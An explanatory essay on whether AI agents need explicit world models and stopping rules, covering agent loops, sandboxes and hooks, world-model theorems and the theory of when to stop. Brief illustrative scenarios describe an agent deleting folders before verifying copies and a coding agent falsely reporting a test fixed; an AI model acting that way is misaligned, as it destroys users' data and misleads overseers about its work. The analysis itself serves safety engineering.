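# Whether AI agents need explicit world models and halting criteria beyond their prompts

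## Instructions, world models and halting criteria: the terms of the question

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and seeing the result. In the agents that now write code, sort files and fill in forms, a large language model chooses the actions. People steer these agents mostly through a prompt, the text given to the model, which contains the goal, rules, warnings about dangers and an instruction to stop when the work is done.

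Researchers and engineers disagree about whether written instructions are enough for an AI agent. Some hold that an agent also needs an explicit world model, a maintained record of what exists, what the agent can affect and what it does not know, together with a halting criterion, a condition that ends the run when it is met. Others reply that a capable language model already has such knowledge in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and that the drawbacks of added structure outweigh its benefits. They disagree partly because "world model", "stop" and especially "need" each have several meanings, and evidence about one meaning can easily be used in an argument about another.

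Suppose a company gives an agent access to a shared drive and tells it, "Archive the old project folders, and stop when you are finished." The drive holds four folders named Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. Archiving a folder means copying it to a slower disk and then deleting the original, and the drive has no backup. Someone edited Cedar last week. Nobody has changed the other three since 2022, but a script that prepares the monthly invoices still reads a price list in Dogwood. Reading a file does not change its modification date.

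### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the runtime or harness, turns that text into actions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the cycle in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. The runtime first assembles the context, which includes the user's request, any standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the history so far. The model responds with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a request in a fixed format, for instance to run a command or read a file. The runtime executes it, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model sends a reply with no tool call, and the runtime then returns that reply to the user.

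With the prompt alone, the folder agent might go through the loop four times. It lists the drive and sees the dates. It calls a copying tool on Alder, Birch and Dogwood, and the tool returns a message that the jobs have started. It deletes the three originals. Then it writes that the old project folders are now in the archive, and the run ends because this message contains no tool call. If the copy of Birch stopped halfway, part of Birch is permanently lost. On the first of the month, the invoice script fails. A capable model may well check the copies and look for scripts before deleting anything, but nothing in this setup requires it to.

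OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works the same way. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that every turn ends with a message to the user, which serves as the termination signal and may be a follow-up question. So the runtime registers the same event whether the agent has finished, is stuck and needs help, or has wrongly concluded that it is finished.

A prompt enters this cycle only through the context, where it makes some replies more likely and others less. Software can act at several other points. In Anthropic's kit, a developer can block a tool or install a hook, a small program that runs before a tool call and can refuse it. If a call is refused, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed. The developer can also cap the number of turns or the money spent. Putting "Do not delete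 folders in use" in the prompt therefore makes such deletions less likely, while a rule that refuses deletion blocks them whatever the model writes.

Codex both describes its sandbox (the restricted area in which commands run) to the model and enforces it. The runtime adds a message to the context that lists the sandbox's file permissions, network access and writable folders, and it separately confines commands to those limits. This confinement covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Likewise, on the shared drive, a rule against deletion in the shell would not stop a file-management tool from deleting files.

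### What a world model holds

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, reports that researchers have used it for predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. *Acting with Reasoning*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives an older and plainer definition, in which a world model represents the state of the world at a particular time, its dynamics, or both. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, give a more demanding definition for language-model agents. They define a world model as a maintained representation of the task, the environment, the tools and the agent itself, which includes a record if the agent can use it to choose,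 verify or revise later actions.

Three parts of a world model matter for steering an agent. The state is what exists, such as which folders there are, when they last changed and which of them have copies. The action model covers what the agent can affect, and lists each action's preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects (what will be true afterwards). The belief state covers what is unknown. Strictly, it is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given everything the agent has observed and done.

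A written version for the shared drive could be as small as this:

| Folder | State | Permitted actions | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | unchanged since 2022, no copy | copy; delete once the copy passes a check | none |
| Birch | unchanged since 2022, copy started | delete once the copy passes a check | is the copy complete? |
| Cedar | edited last week | none | none |
| Dogwood | unchanged since 2022, no copy | copy only | does anything still read it? |

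A note beside it would describe the actions. Copying requires free space on the archive disk and is easy to undo. Deleting an original can be undone only while a complete copy exists.

The belief state changes in two steps, which Zhu sets out for the general case. Write b(s) for the probability that the agent gives to state s. When it takes action a, it first predicts:

b⁻(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

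The term P(s′ | s, a) is the transition function, the probability of each next state s′ given the present state and the action. In words: for every state the world might now be in, add up all the ways of having got there, each weighted by how probable its starting point was. The agent then makes an observation o and corrects the prediction by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′) · b⁻(s′) / N

States that made the observation likely gain probability and the others lose it. N is the sum of P(o | s′) · b⁻(s′) over all states, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

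In the Birch example, the agent gives a complete copy a probability of zero before the copying job. If 95 jobs in 100 finish intact, the prediction step raises that probability to 0.95 without checking the disk. The correction step compares the two sets of files and moves the probability close to one or close to zero. The agent that deleted the originals straight away acted on the prediction and skipped the correction.

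Dogwood needs the correction step more. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.3 that something still uses the folder, and searches the company's scripts for its name. Suppose also that the search finds a mention 60 per cent of the time when a folder is in use, and 10 per cent of the time when it is not, because some dead scripts still mention unused folders. Searching changes nothing on the drive, so the prediction step leaves the belief at 0.3. A mention raises it to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07) = 0.72. Finding no mention lowers it to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.63) = 0.16, which is still well above zero. These figures are guesses, and an agent on a real drive would have nothing better. The column of open questions is a crude substitute for them, but it preserves the important distinction between "found no sign of use" and "not in use" by recording them as different entries.

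To plan, an agent uses its world model to predict the results of candidate sequences of actions, then picks the sequence with the best predicted result. Usually it carries out only the first action, observes what happened and plans again, so that errors in the model's predictions do not accumulate.

How much of a model an agent should keep is a separate question. Poole and Mackworth describe two extremes. At one, an agent navigates by dead reckoning, updating its model from its own actions without observing the world. This works until small errors accumulate or a colleague renames a folder. At the other, a purely reactive agent acts on what it observes at each moment and updates no internal record. Filtering, the two-step update above, lies between them. Poole and Mackworth also note that the best model usually depends on what the agent will use it for. The folder table, for example, has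 no column for file formats because the task doesn't depend on them.

The table could also never be complete. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts a player outside a video game, who can hold the whole game in his head, with an agent that is part of the world it acts on. The agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. It may also have to account for itself as an object in that world. This could literally be the case on the shared drive if the agent's own configuration file is in Alder.

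Current agents do have pieces of all this. According to Upreti and colleagues, the pieces are scattered across prompts, model weights, databases, tools and controller code, where developers find them hard to inspect and update. The action model, for example, usually exists only as an ordinary-language description of each tool. Upreti and colleagues recommend writing it in a formal planning language, with preconditions and effects, so that a program can check it.

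### When a run should end

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) defines a loop as agents "repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met". Stop conditions come in three kinds.

An agent may stop because the work is done, which a completion check tests. For the shared drive, the check could be that every folder on the list either has a verified copy and no original, or is marked "keep". The agent may also have reason to abandon the work because continuing would not help, for example when the archive disk is full, or to hand it over because someone else has to make the next decision, for example when only the finance department can say whether Dogwood is in use. Finally, the run may reach a limit, such as sixty tool calls or half an hour. A limit is a hard bound when the runtime enforces it regardless of what the model writes.

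A command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows all three. The user states a completion condition, and Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that a small, fast model checks the condition after each turn and returns a verdict of not yet met, met or impossible. Claude Code also stops pursuing the goal when it meets an error that the user has to fix, in effect handing the task over, and the user can cap the number of attempts. In the ordinary loop, by contrast, the model doing the work also judges whether it has finished or needs more information.

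A separate evaluator means the agent no longer judges its own work, but the evaluator receives only the condition and the conversation so far, so its judgment still depends on what the agent chose to look at. If the folder agent compared the copies with the originals, the evaluator can use the result, but the conversation will contain nothing about the invoice script if the agent never looked for it.

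Upreti and colleagues invent an example in which an agent skips even a simple check. A coding agent has to repair a failing test. It edits a file, reruns the test and gets a different failure. It then makes another edit, accidentally restores the original mistake, and reports the test fixed without rerunning it. Each step could look reasonable on its own. Upreti and colleagues attribute the false report in part to control flow that had no rule requiring verification before stopping. Because the example is invented, it shows how this failure can arise but not how often it does.

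Reaching a limit on turns or spending does not show whether an agent has met its goal. Anthropic's SDK documentation describes a four-turn session that fixes failing tests, and notes that a two-turn cap would have ended it before the first edit. The runtime marks a run stopped by the cap with a separate error code, so the developer can distinguish it from a successful one. A run can also exceed its spending cap, because the runtime adds up the cost after each reply arrives. The overrun can be the price of one reply, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

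The three kinds of stop depend on the world model to different degrees. A completion check needs some record of the state, because nobody can confirm that all the old folders are in the archive without a list of which folders count as old. A decision to hand over depends on knowing what is unknown or which actions the agent cannot take. A cap of sixty tool calls requires no knowledge of the drive.

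### What "need" can mean

The claim that an agent needs a world model can mean that a competent agent must contain one in some form, perhaps only in its weights, where nobody can read it directly. Mathematicians can try to prove this kind of claim, and Jonathan Richens and colleagues have done so for agents that can reach a wide enough range of goals.

It can also mean that someone must write the model down as a text, table or program that people and other software can read, test and correct. This is an engineering claim, and the natural test is to run the same agent with and without the written model and compare results and cost.

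People often make a third claim alongside these two, that some boundary or stop must be enforced outside the language model, where no output of the model can override it. This claim is about control and may not involve a world model.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. The folder agent's weights may well contain the knowledge that a deletion without a backup is final, and the agent may still delete Birch too early. A perfect table of folders in a text file does not by itself prevent a deletion. Read-only access to the drive protects Dogwood even if the agent has no idea what Dogwood is. A proof that capable agents contain world models therefore does not support the advice to write one down, and a sceptic could cite it as a reason not to bother.

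The line between a prompt and a written world model is also less sharp than the dispute suggests, since anyone can paste the folder table into the prompt. Codex does something similar on a very small scale. Its runtime inserts a message giving the current working directory and shell type, and appends an updated one when the directory changes. Codex also provides a tool with which the model keeps a written plan. Both records reach the model as text, but the runtime maintains the first from facts it has at hand, while the model maintains the plan from its own account of events. Similarly, if the agent itself enters "Birch: archived" in the folder table, the row records the agent's claim, whereas a program that makes the entry after comparing the files records the result of that comparison.

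Whether the record lasts also depends on how it is maintained. When a long run fills the context, the runtime replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. It advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the runtime inserts into every request. Putting a table in that file would keep it in the context, but someone would still have to update the rows to keep it accurate. The important distinction is therefore between a record that only the model writes and relies on, and one that something else updates and checks.

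### The opposing claims

Those who want explicit structure say that an agent with a maintained, readable world model and a checkable stopping rule will fail less often, and that people can find and repair the failures that remain. Upreti and colleagues predict that such agents should score higher on measures like consistency over time and revision after failure, even when compared with agents that complete the same number of tasks. They leave the experiments to future work and allow that a purely neural agent could in principle do as well.

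Opponents of explicit world models argue that training already supplies one, so a written copy adds expense and can go out of date. Zhu explains how this could happen when a language model is trained to predict what comes next in sequences of alternating observations and actions. Predicting the actions teaches it a policy, or way of choosing what to do, and predicting the observations teaches it the effects of actions, so a single training objective yields both without a separate world model. In robotics, Zhu reports that Fast-WAM, a system that learned to predict future video frames and actions together, could afterwards act without predicting any frames and performed about as well as systems that kept predicting them. Zhu also cautions that a model that produces plausible sequences may still be wrong about the effects of actions, particularly under unfamiliar interventions and over long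 runs.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made an older argument against written models, one that doesn't depend on training. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he held that explicit models of the world get in the way, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model, looking when it needs a fact. Brooks later remarked that critics often took him to advocate no representation at all. A passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* shows him rejecting a narrower idea, that a machine needs "an objective model of the world with individuated entities, tracked and identified over time", which describes a table with one row for each folder.

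Brooks wanted AI research to rest on mobile robots. Oren Etzioni answered in *Intelligence without Robots* that operating systems and databases are also real environments, and cheaper ones in which to build and test agents. Today's agents mostly work in such environments, and in some ways Brooks's advice suits them better than it suited robots. Listing a directory takes one tool call and avoids the errors caused by camera noise or a slipping wheel, so checking again is often better than relying on a stored row that may be out of date. The advice works as long as the agent can observe the fact it needs and undo a mistake. The folder agent can check whether Birch's copy is complete, but it can't see what deleting Dogwood breaks until the invoice script next runs.

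## Theorems on whether a capable agent must contain a world model

Researchers have been trying since 1970 to prove that a competent agent must contain a model of its world, whether explicit or implicit. The early results apply to regulators, devices that hold something steady against disturbances, and they prove less than people often claim. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a much stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. They showed that if an agent can pursue many different goals, anyone who could give it enough of them could work out from its choices alone how its environment behaves.

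### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, describe regulation with three quantities. S is the state of the system, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, which S and R determine together. In one of their examples the regulator is a cow's nervous system, which registers cold air at the skin and generates extra heat before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, and they measure the variation by entropy:

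H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes spread out more evenly.

The proof assumes that the states occur with fixed probabilities. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Taking the action with the more common outcome more often would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower the entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was already optimal. So all the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Choosing at random among these actions gains nothing, so the simplest optimal regulator takes one fixed action in each state.

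Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model of the system. They conclude that their theorem will "change the status of model-making from optional to compulsory". They also concede that optimal regulators that keep the pointless random choice are not models in this sense.

The weak point is the definition of "model". Suppose that closing a valve keeps the water in a tank at the same level whatever the weather. The optimal regulator closes the valve and leaves it closed. Because it takes one fixed action in each state, it meets the definition of a model of the weather, even though it ignores the weather. Richens and colleagues make this objection more generally, noting that the mapping from states to actions could assign the same action to every state.

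Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. A regulator that just copied its input to its output would therefore count as a model of a system of any complexity. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* reports that the original paper on the theorem has more than 1,700 citations and that people still dispute whether that paper proves what its title claims.

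Control theory has a narrower but more informative result. In 1976 B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham set out the internal model principle for systems described by differential equations. To cancel a certain kind of disturbance completely, and to keep doing so when the system's parameters shift slightly, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

A heater in a room with a constant draught shows why. Once the room is at the right temperature, the error is zero, but the heater must keep supplying enough extra heat to offset the draught. A controller whose output is proportional to the error cannot do this, because zero error would mean zero extra heat. The controller needs a component that, like the draught, stays constant without any input. An integrator, which adds up past errors, does this. To cancel a draught that varied like a sine wave, the controller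 would need an oscillator of the same frequency.

Even here, the controller contains a model of only the disturbance, and a very limited one. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both this principle and the good regulator theorem define "internal model" so broadly that the term covers systems that do not use one. If so, neither result is evidence that agents need models in the ordinary sense.

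Researchers in artificial life have also built many simulated agents that perform tasks with no apparent internal model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, take this as a sign that the 1970 theorem does not easily extend beyond its restricted setting. Their replacement theorem makes a weaker claim, about how an observer can interpret an agent that regulates successfully rather than about the agent's parts.

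### How limited memory can force a model

Wentworth's repair first gives the regulator sensor data instead of the state itself. If the data are enough to work out the state, the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it first worked out the state and then discarded the data. If they are not enough, a regulator that maximises expected utility behaves as if it first calculated the probability of each possible state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the argument to outcomes that are partly random. But a regulator can behave this way without ever performing the calculation. To show that the regulator must contain an actual model, Wentworth adds a delay and a limit on memory.

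Suppose an agent inspects the shared drive on Monday and keeps a note of what it found. On Friday someone assigns it a task, which could be to free space, restore a folder or explain a failed invoice run. The agent must act on the note without looking at the drive again. Wentworth asks what the shortest note must contain for the agent to choose the best action for any task it might be given.

If two inspections would leave the agent with the same probabilities for every state of the drive, the best action is the same after both, whatever the task, so a note that distinguished them would waste space. If they would leave it with different probabilities, and the range of possible tasks is wide enough, the best actions differ for at least one task, and a note that did not distinguish them would lead to a mistake on that task. The shortest adequate note therefore records only the probabilities,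 which are the agent's belief state, in some encoding.

This is a real model, but it depends on four conditions. The agent must decide optimally, the information must arrive at different times, storage must be scarce enough that the agent keeps only the minimum, and the later information must be able to select among enough tasks. The last condition is demanding. In the earlier example, searching the company's scripts left the agent with a belief of either 0.72 or 0.16 that something still used Dogwood. If a task makes archiving the best action only below 0.5, the note has to distinguish those two beliefs. For the note to have to distinguish 0.72 from 0.70, Friday's tasks must include one whose best action changes between those values.

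The storage condition often fails for agents built on language models. An agent that keeps its whole transcript in context has stored the raw data and can wait to interpret them until the task arrives. The argument applies better when the runtime replaces old context with a short summary, though nothing ensures that the summary is optimal.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues set aside memory and ask what an agent must have learned if it succeeds at a wide enough range of goals. They model the environment as a controlled Markov process, with a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), but no reward. They assume finitely many states, at least two actions, transition probabilities that stay fixed over time, and an agent that sees the whole state. They also assume that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

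A basic goal is a condition that must hold now, at the next step, or eventually. Basic goals can form a sequence that the agent must achieve in order, and "or" can join several sequences into a larger goal. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps, each with its intended result, or find an engineer and report the fault.

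The agent is a fixed rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns the next action. Its competence has to meet a standard set by the failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible agent would reach a goal 60 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it at least 54 per cent of the time. The definition sets no conditions on how the agent was trained or what is inside it.

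Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the transition function with a known limit on its error, so a representation of the present state alone would not count. They prove that the agent's policy fully determines such an estimate.

### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof is a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose an outsider wants to know the probability P that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The outsider gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways. Both require the agent to make N attempts at taking action a in state s, returning to s between attempts. The first way requires reaching s′ in at most k of the attempts, and the second requires reaching it in more than k.

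The agent must choose with its first action, taking action a for "at most k" successes or a different action b for "more than k". After that it cannot influence how often the transition succeeds. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin, and a good agent chooses the more likely option. The outsider repeats the question with larger and larger k and notes the k at which the agent switches from b to a.

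Suppose P = 0.3 and there are ten attempts. The chance of at most two successes is 0.38, so the best agent chooses "more than two". The chance of at most three is 0.65, so at k = 3 it switches to "at most three". The outsider divides three by ten and estimates P as 0.3.

An imperfect agent may change sides too early or too late, but δ limits how far off it can be. With δ = 0.1, the agent in this example must still change at three, because backing "at most two" would succeed with probability 0.38, and it needs at least nine tenths of 0.62. With δ = 0.5, it may change at two, three or four, and the outsider learns only that P is roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

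The outsider recovers the whole transition function by repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state. The agent therefore needs to be competent only at the goals that the procedure uses. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the result, and the opening move adds one more, so a goal with ten attempts has depth 21.

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar procedures. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model. Their new procedure derives the world model from a policy and its goals.

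### How accurate the recovered model is

If P̂ is the outsider's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The limit shrinks as the agent copes with deeper goals (larger n) or fails less often (smaller δ). A few cases show the sizes involved:

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | 0.24 |
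| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 22,001 | 0.001 |

At depth 11 the guarantee is weak, since a true probability of 0.5 could be estimated as anything from about 0.26 to 0.74. By depth 101 it is fairly tight. Depth can also make up for a low success rate. In the third row, an agent guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate still yields a good estimate if that guarantee holds for goals a thousand sub-goals deep. For agents that are nearly optimal and capable of deep goals, Richens and colleagues derive a tighter limit on the error, which falls roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

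For a rare event, such as one with a probability of one in a hundred, the permitted error at depth 101 is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. Reducing the error to a tenth of the probability requires goals about 22,000 sub-goals deep. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude that agents with limited horizons need only learn the more common transitions. This matters for an agent working on real files, because the serious mistakes may well be among the rare events.

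The assumption that every state can be reached from every other leaves a second gap. The procedure needs the agent to return to the same state and try the same action many times. If an agent deletes the only copy of a folder on a drive without a backup, no sequence of actions can bring it back, so the theorem does not apply to that environment. It could apply to a version of the drive without the delete command, and it would then show that the agent had learned about copying, listing and searching. An agent may know what deletion does, but this proof does not show that it does.

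### Short horizons and a small experiment

The result depends on goals of more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that a myopic agent, which pursues only goals about the next state, need not have learned any transition probabilities, even if it performs perfectly. In an environment where every action has the same chance of producing each result, every choice is optimal for a next-step goal, whatever those chances are, so an observer cannot infer them from the agent's choices. In general, a myopic agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The theorem is therefore compatible with the purely reactive robots that Brooks had in mind, as long as their tasks don't require many steps in sequence.

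Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. Using deeper goals reduced the average error in the recovered probabilities less when agents had little experience. When the maximum goal depth rose from 10 to 600, the error fell from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for those trained on 10,000.

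The trained agents did not meet the theorem's standard. Each failed completely at some goals, which makes the guaranteed limit on the error useless. The recovered model was still fairly accurate, and its average error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that do meet the standard. This is encouraging for applying the idea to real agents, which are likely to be very good at some tasks and hopeless at others.

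The experiment is weaker evidence on whether agents that weren't built around a model acquire one, because all the agents it tested were model-based. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with that estimate. The extraction procedure then recovered the estimate without access to it. This shows that the procedure works on agents already known to contain a model.

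It was also very small. A drive with 100 folders, each either archived or not, has about 10³⁰ states, too many to question an agent about one by one. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable procedures to future work.

### Random choices, hidden states and causes

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the whole state. Language-model agents usually satisfy neither condition, since they sample their output and see only what their tools return. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions, but each removal involves a tradeoff.

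If an agent chooses at random, the result holds only when its failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices would carry no information about P. Below that threshold, the agent has to favour the likelier side whenever the difference is large enough, so an outsider who sees the probabilities of its choices can again estimate P. The error bound is looser than for an agent that doesn't randomise. When P is one half, δ is 0.1 and the goals have depth 101, the bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

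Cifuentes extends the result to hidden states and proves that, surprisingly, it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals require skill only in the opening move, when the agent must know which count of successes is more likely. After that it can act at random, because in the long run it will be in state s and take action a as often as necessary. The goals are stated in terms of the true states, so the agent needs the true probabilities to choose well between them, even though it could never see whether it had succeeded.

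Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the framework. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, and all states produced the same observation, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. The proof also doesn't penalize taking longer to reach a goal, and Cifuentes suggests that rewarding speed might make the result false. In practice, these reservations matter more than the theorem, because people give agents goals that they expect someone to be able to check, and they don't want an agent that reaches them by wandering.

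The original goals are enormous when written out, since "exactly three successes in ten attempts" alone covers 120 different orders of events. Cifuentes also improves on them by using a choice between two unbroken runs, such as one success or four failures in a row. If P is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to one success, and one success to four failures in a row (0.24). Those two choices place P between about 0.28 and 0.32. For agents that do not randomise, the error falls roughly as log n divided by n, faster than the original limit, and the agent has to be competent only at these much simpler goals.

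A transition function omits part of what people usually expect from a world model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents which variables influence which others. The 2025 theorem concerns new goals in the same environment, and Richens and colleagues point out that pursuing these takes strictly less knowledge than adapting to changes in the environment.

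Suppose a warning flag on the archive disk and failed copying jobs always appear in the same time step. The transition function gives the probability that they appear together, but it does not show whether the flag makes the jobs fail (perhaps because the copying program refuses to run while the flag is up) or the failed jobs raise the flag. An agent can plan well without knowing this as long as nothing changes. If an administrator disables the flag, however, the agent needs to know which causes which to predict whether copying will succeed. An agent that moves from one company's drive to another's often faces such changes, so the causal theorem describes its situation better, although the theorem's premise of wide adaptability is harder to satisfy.

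### Whether a model in the policy is a model in the machine

These extraction results all concern what an outsider could work out from an agent's behaviour. They do not locate the model inside the agent. The procedure would extract accurate transition probabilities from a table that lists the right action for every history and every goal, even though nothing in the table predicts anything. Nobody could build such a table, since the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes. A real agent must compress its knowledge somehow, and a world model is one way to do that, but the theorems do not show that it is the only way.

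People who work on the mathematical foundations of agency have discussed this as the agent structure problem. In a short 2019 post, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Wentworth (2022) gave his own version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* and offered a bounty for progress, according to *Agent structure problem*, a page on the history of the idea. The page calls the problem a "pre-formal conjecture", meaning that nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to prove. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes a later project that tried to do so but ran out of time before finding and proving a theorem.

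Alex Flint offered a counterexample in the comments on Wentworth's post. His first agent improves a model of the world in small steps, then uses the finished model to improve a plan. His second agent mixes the two processes. It starts with a rough plan, samples a batch of candidate models, and scores each by how well it meets the modelling objective. It then adjusts the plan slightly based on each model, giving more weight to those with better scores, and repeats the cycle with a new batch. Flint argues that the second agent ends up with the same plan as the first. Its memory never holds a model that represents its overall view of the world.

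Another commenter doubted that this agent avoids modelling, since it still has to find out which models are good. The doubt is fair, because the agent does use candidate models in forming its plan. But it has no entry for its beliefs about Dogwood that someone could look up and correct. Flint's version also needs more computation than the original. He said it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning apart. Wentworth's result on memory supports that idea a little, because there the need to store as little as possible makes the agent store a belief state.

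Richens and colleagues acknowledge a corresponding limit of their theorem, which proves that the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. Their experiment offers a mild illustration. The agents did plan with their models, and the models recovered from the most-trained agents were accurate, yet every agent still failed completely at some goals. An agent can know an environment well on average and still make a disastrous choice in a particular case.

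Richens and colleagues nevertheless see the theorem as a reason to build agents around an explicit model. They argue that if a general agent has to learn a model anyway, the difficulty of modelling is no longer a reason to leave it out, and that a separate model brings advantages in planning, interpretability and safety. The first claim follows from the proof for agents and environments that satisfy its assumptions, but the claimed advantages are an engineering judgment that the proof does not address. They also propose extracting models from agents that nobody can otherwise inspect, so that supervisors can check the agents' plans. This would require an extraction procedure that scales far beyond 20 states.

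The theorems have even less to do with halting criteria. A goal in this framework can require that something happen eventually, and the agent succeeds if it happens at any point. The agent doesn't have to recognise that it has succeeded or stop at that point. In Cifuentes's version, the agent can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has.

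## The theory of when an agent should stop

An agent could know its environment as well as the theorems require and still have no reason to stop working. Even a goal with a clear endpoint, such as filling a cauldron, may not provide one, because an agent is rarely certain that it has succeeded. If it only tries to make success more likely, it can nearly always do one more thing to improve its chances.

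### Why a goal does not supply a stop

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, takes an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines the broom running a program that searches for actions with a high expected score. Extra buckets earn nothing once the cauldron is full, but the broom keeps adding water and floods the room. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so even when the broom is 99.9 per cent confident that the cauldron is full, another bucket raises the expected score a little.

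Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, also argues that limiting the score an AI can earn doesn't limit the effort it puts in. In its example, an AI has to paint one car pink. If success scores 1 and failure 0, a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still ranks above one with a 0.999 chance.

Suppose the folder agent has archived everything and estimates a 0.01 probability that something went wrong. Each further check, including repairing any fault it finds, halves that probability. Success is worth 1, and each check reduces the payoff by 0.001.

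| Check | Failure probability afterwards | Gain from the check | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00025 |
| 4 | 0.000625 | 0.000625 | −0.000375 |

Only the first three checks are worth the resources they use, so the agent should stop after the third and accept a failure probability of about one in 800. If checks used no resources, every further check would be worth making and the agent would never stop.

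Even a small penalty for effort is enough to make an agent stop. Because the gain halves with each check, making the penalty per check a thousand times smaller justifies only ten more checks, thirteen instead of three. The broom's problem is that its score includes no penalty for effort, and Soares points out that the score also omits other things Mickey cares about. On the shared drive, an agent might count its own time but not the slowdown for everyone else while it compares files. It would then stop at the wrong point, even though its arithmetic was right.

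Soares adds that a system with a limited overall goal can contain parts with open-ended goals, such as a subprocess that keeps trying to reduce memory use. A stopping rule for the main task would not necessarily stop that subprocess.

This argument is about agents that choose the action with the highest expected score. An agent built on a language model may not work like that, and since its run ends whenever it replies without a tool call, it may well stop too early. But the instruction "archive the old project folders" still doesn't specify how much effort extra certainty is worth, so that trade-off has to come from somewhere else.

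### Satisficing

One reply is to use a satisficer, an agent that accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.995, the folder agent in the table could stop after one check.

It could also go on to make forty. Arbital objects that the threshold allows the agent to stop but doesn't rule out extreme plans, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also meets it. Commenters on Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* made the related objection that the definition doesn't specify what a satisficer does when several actions are good enough.

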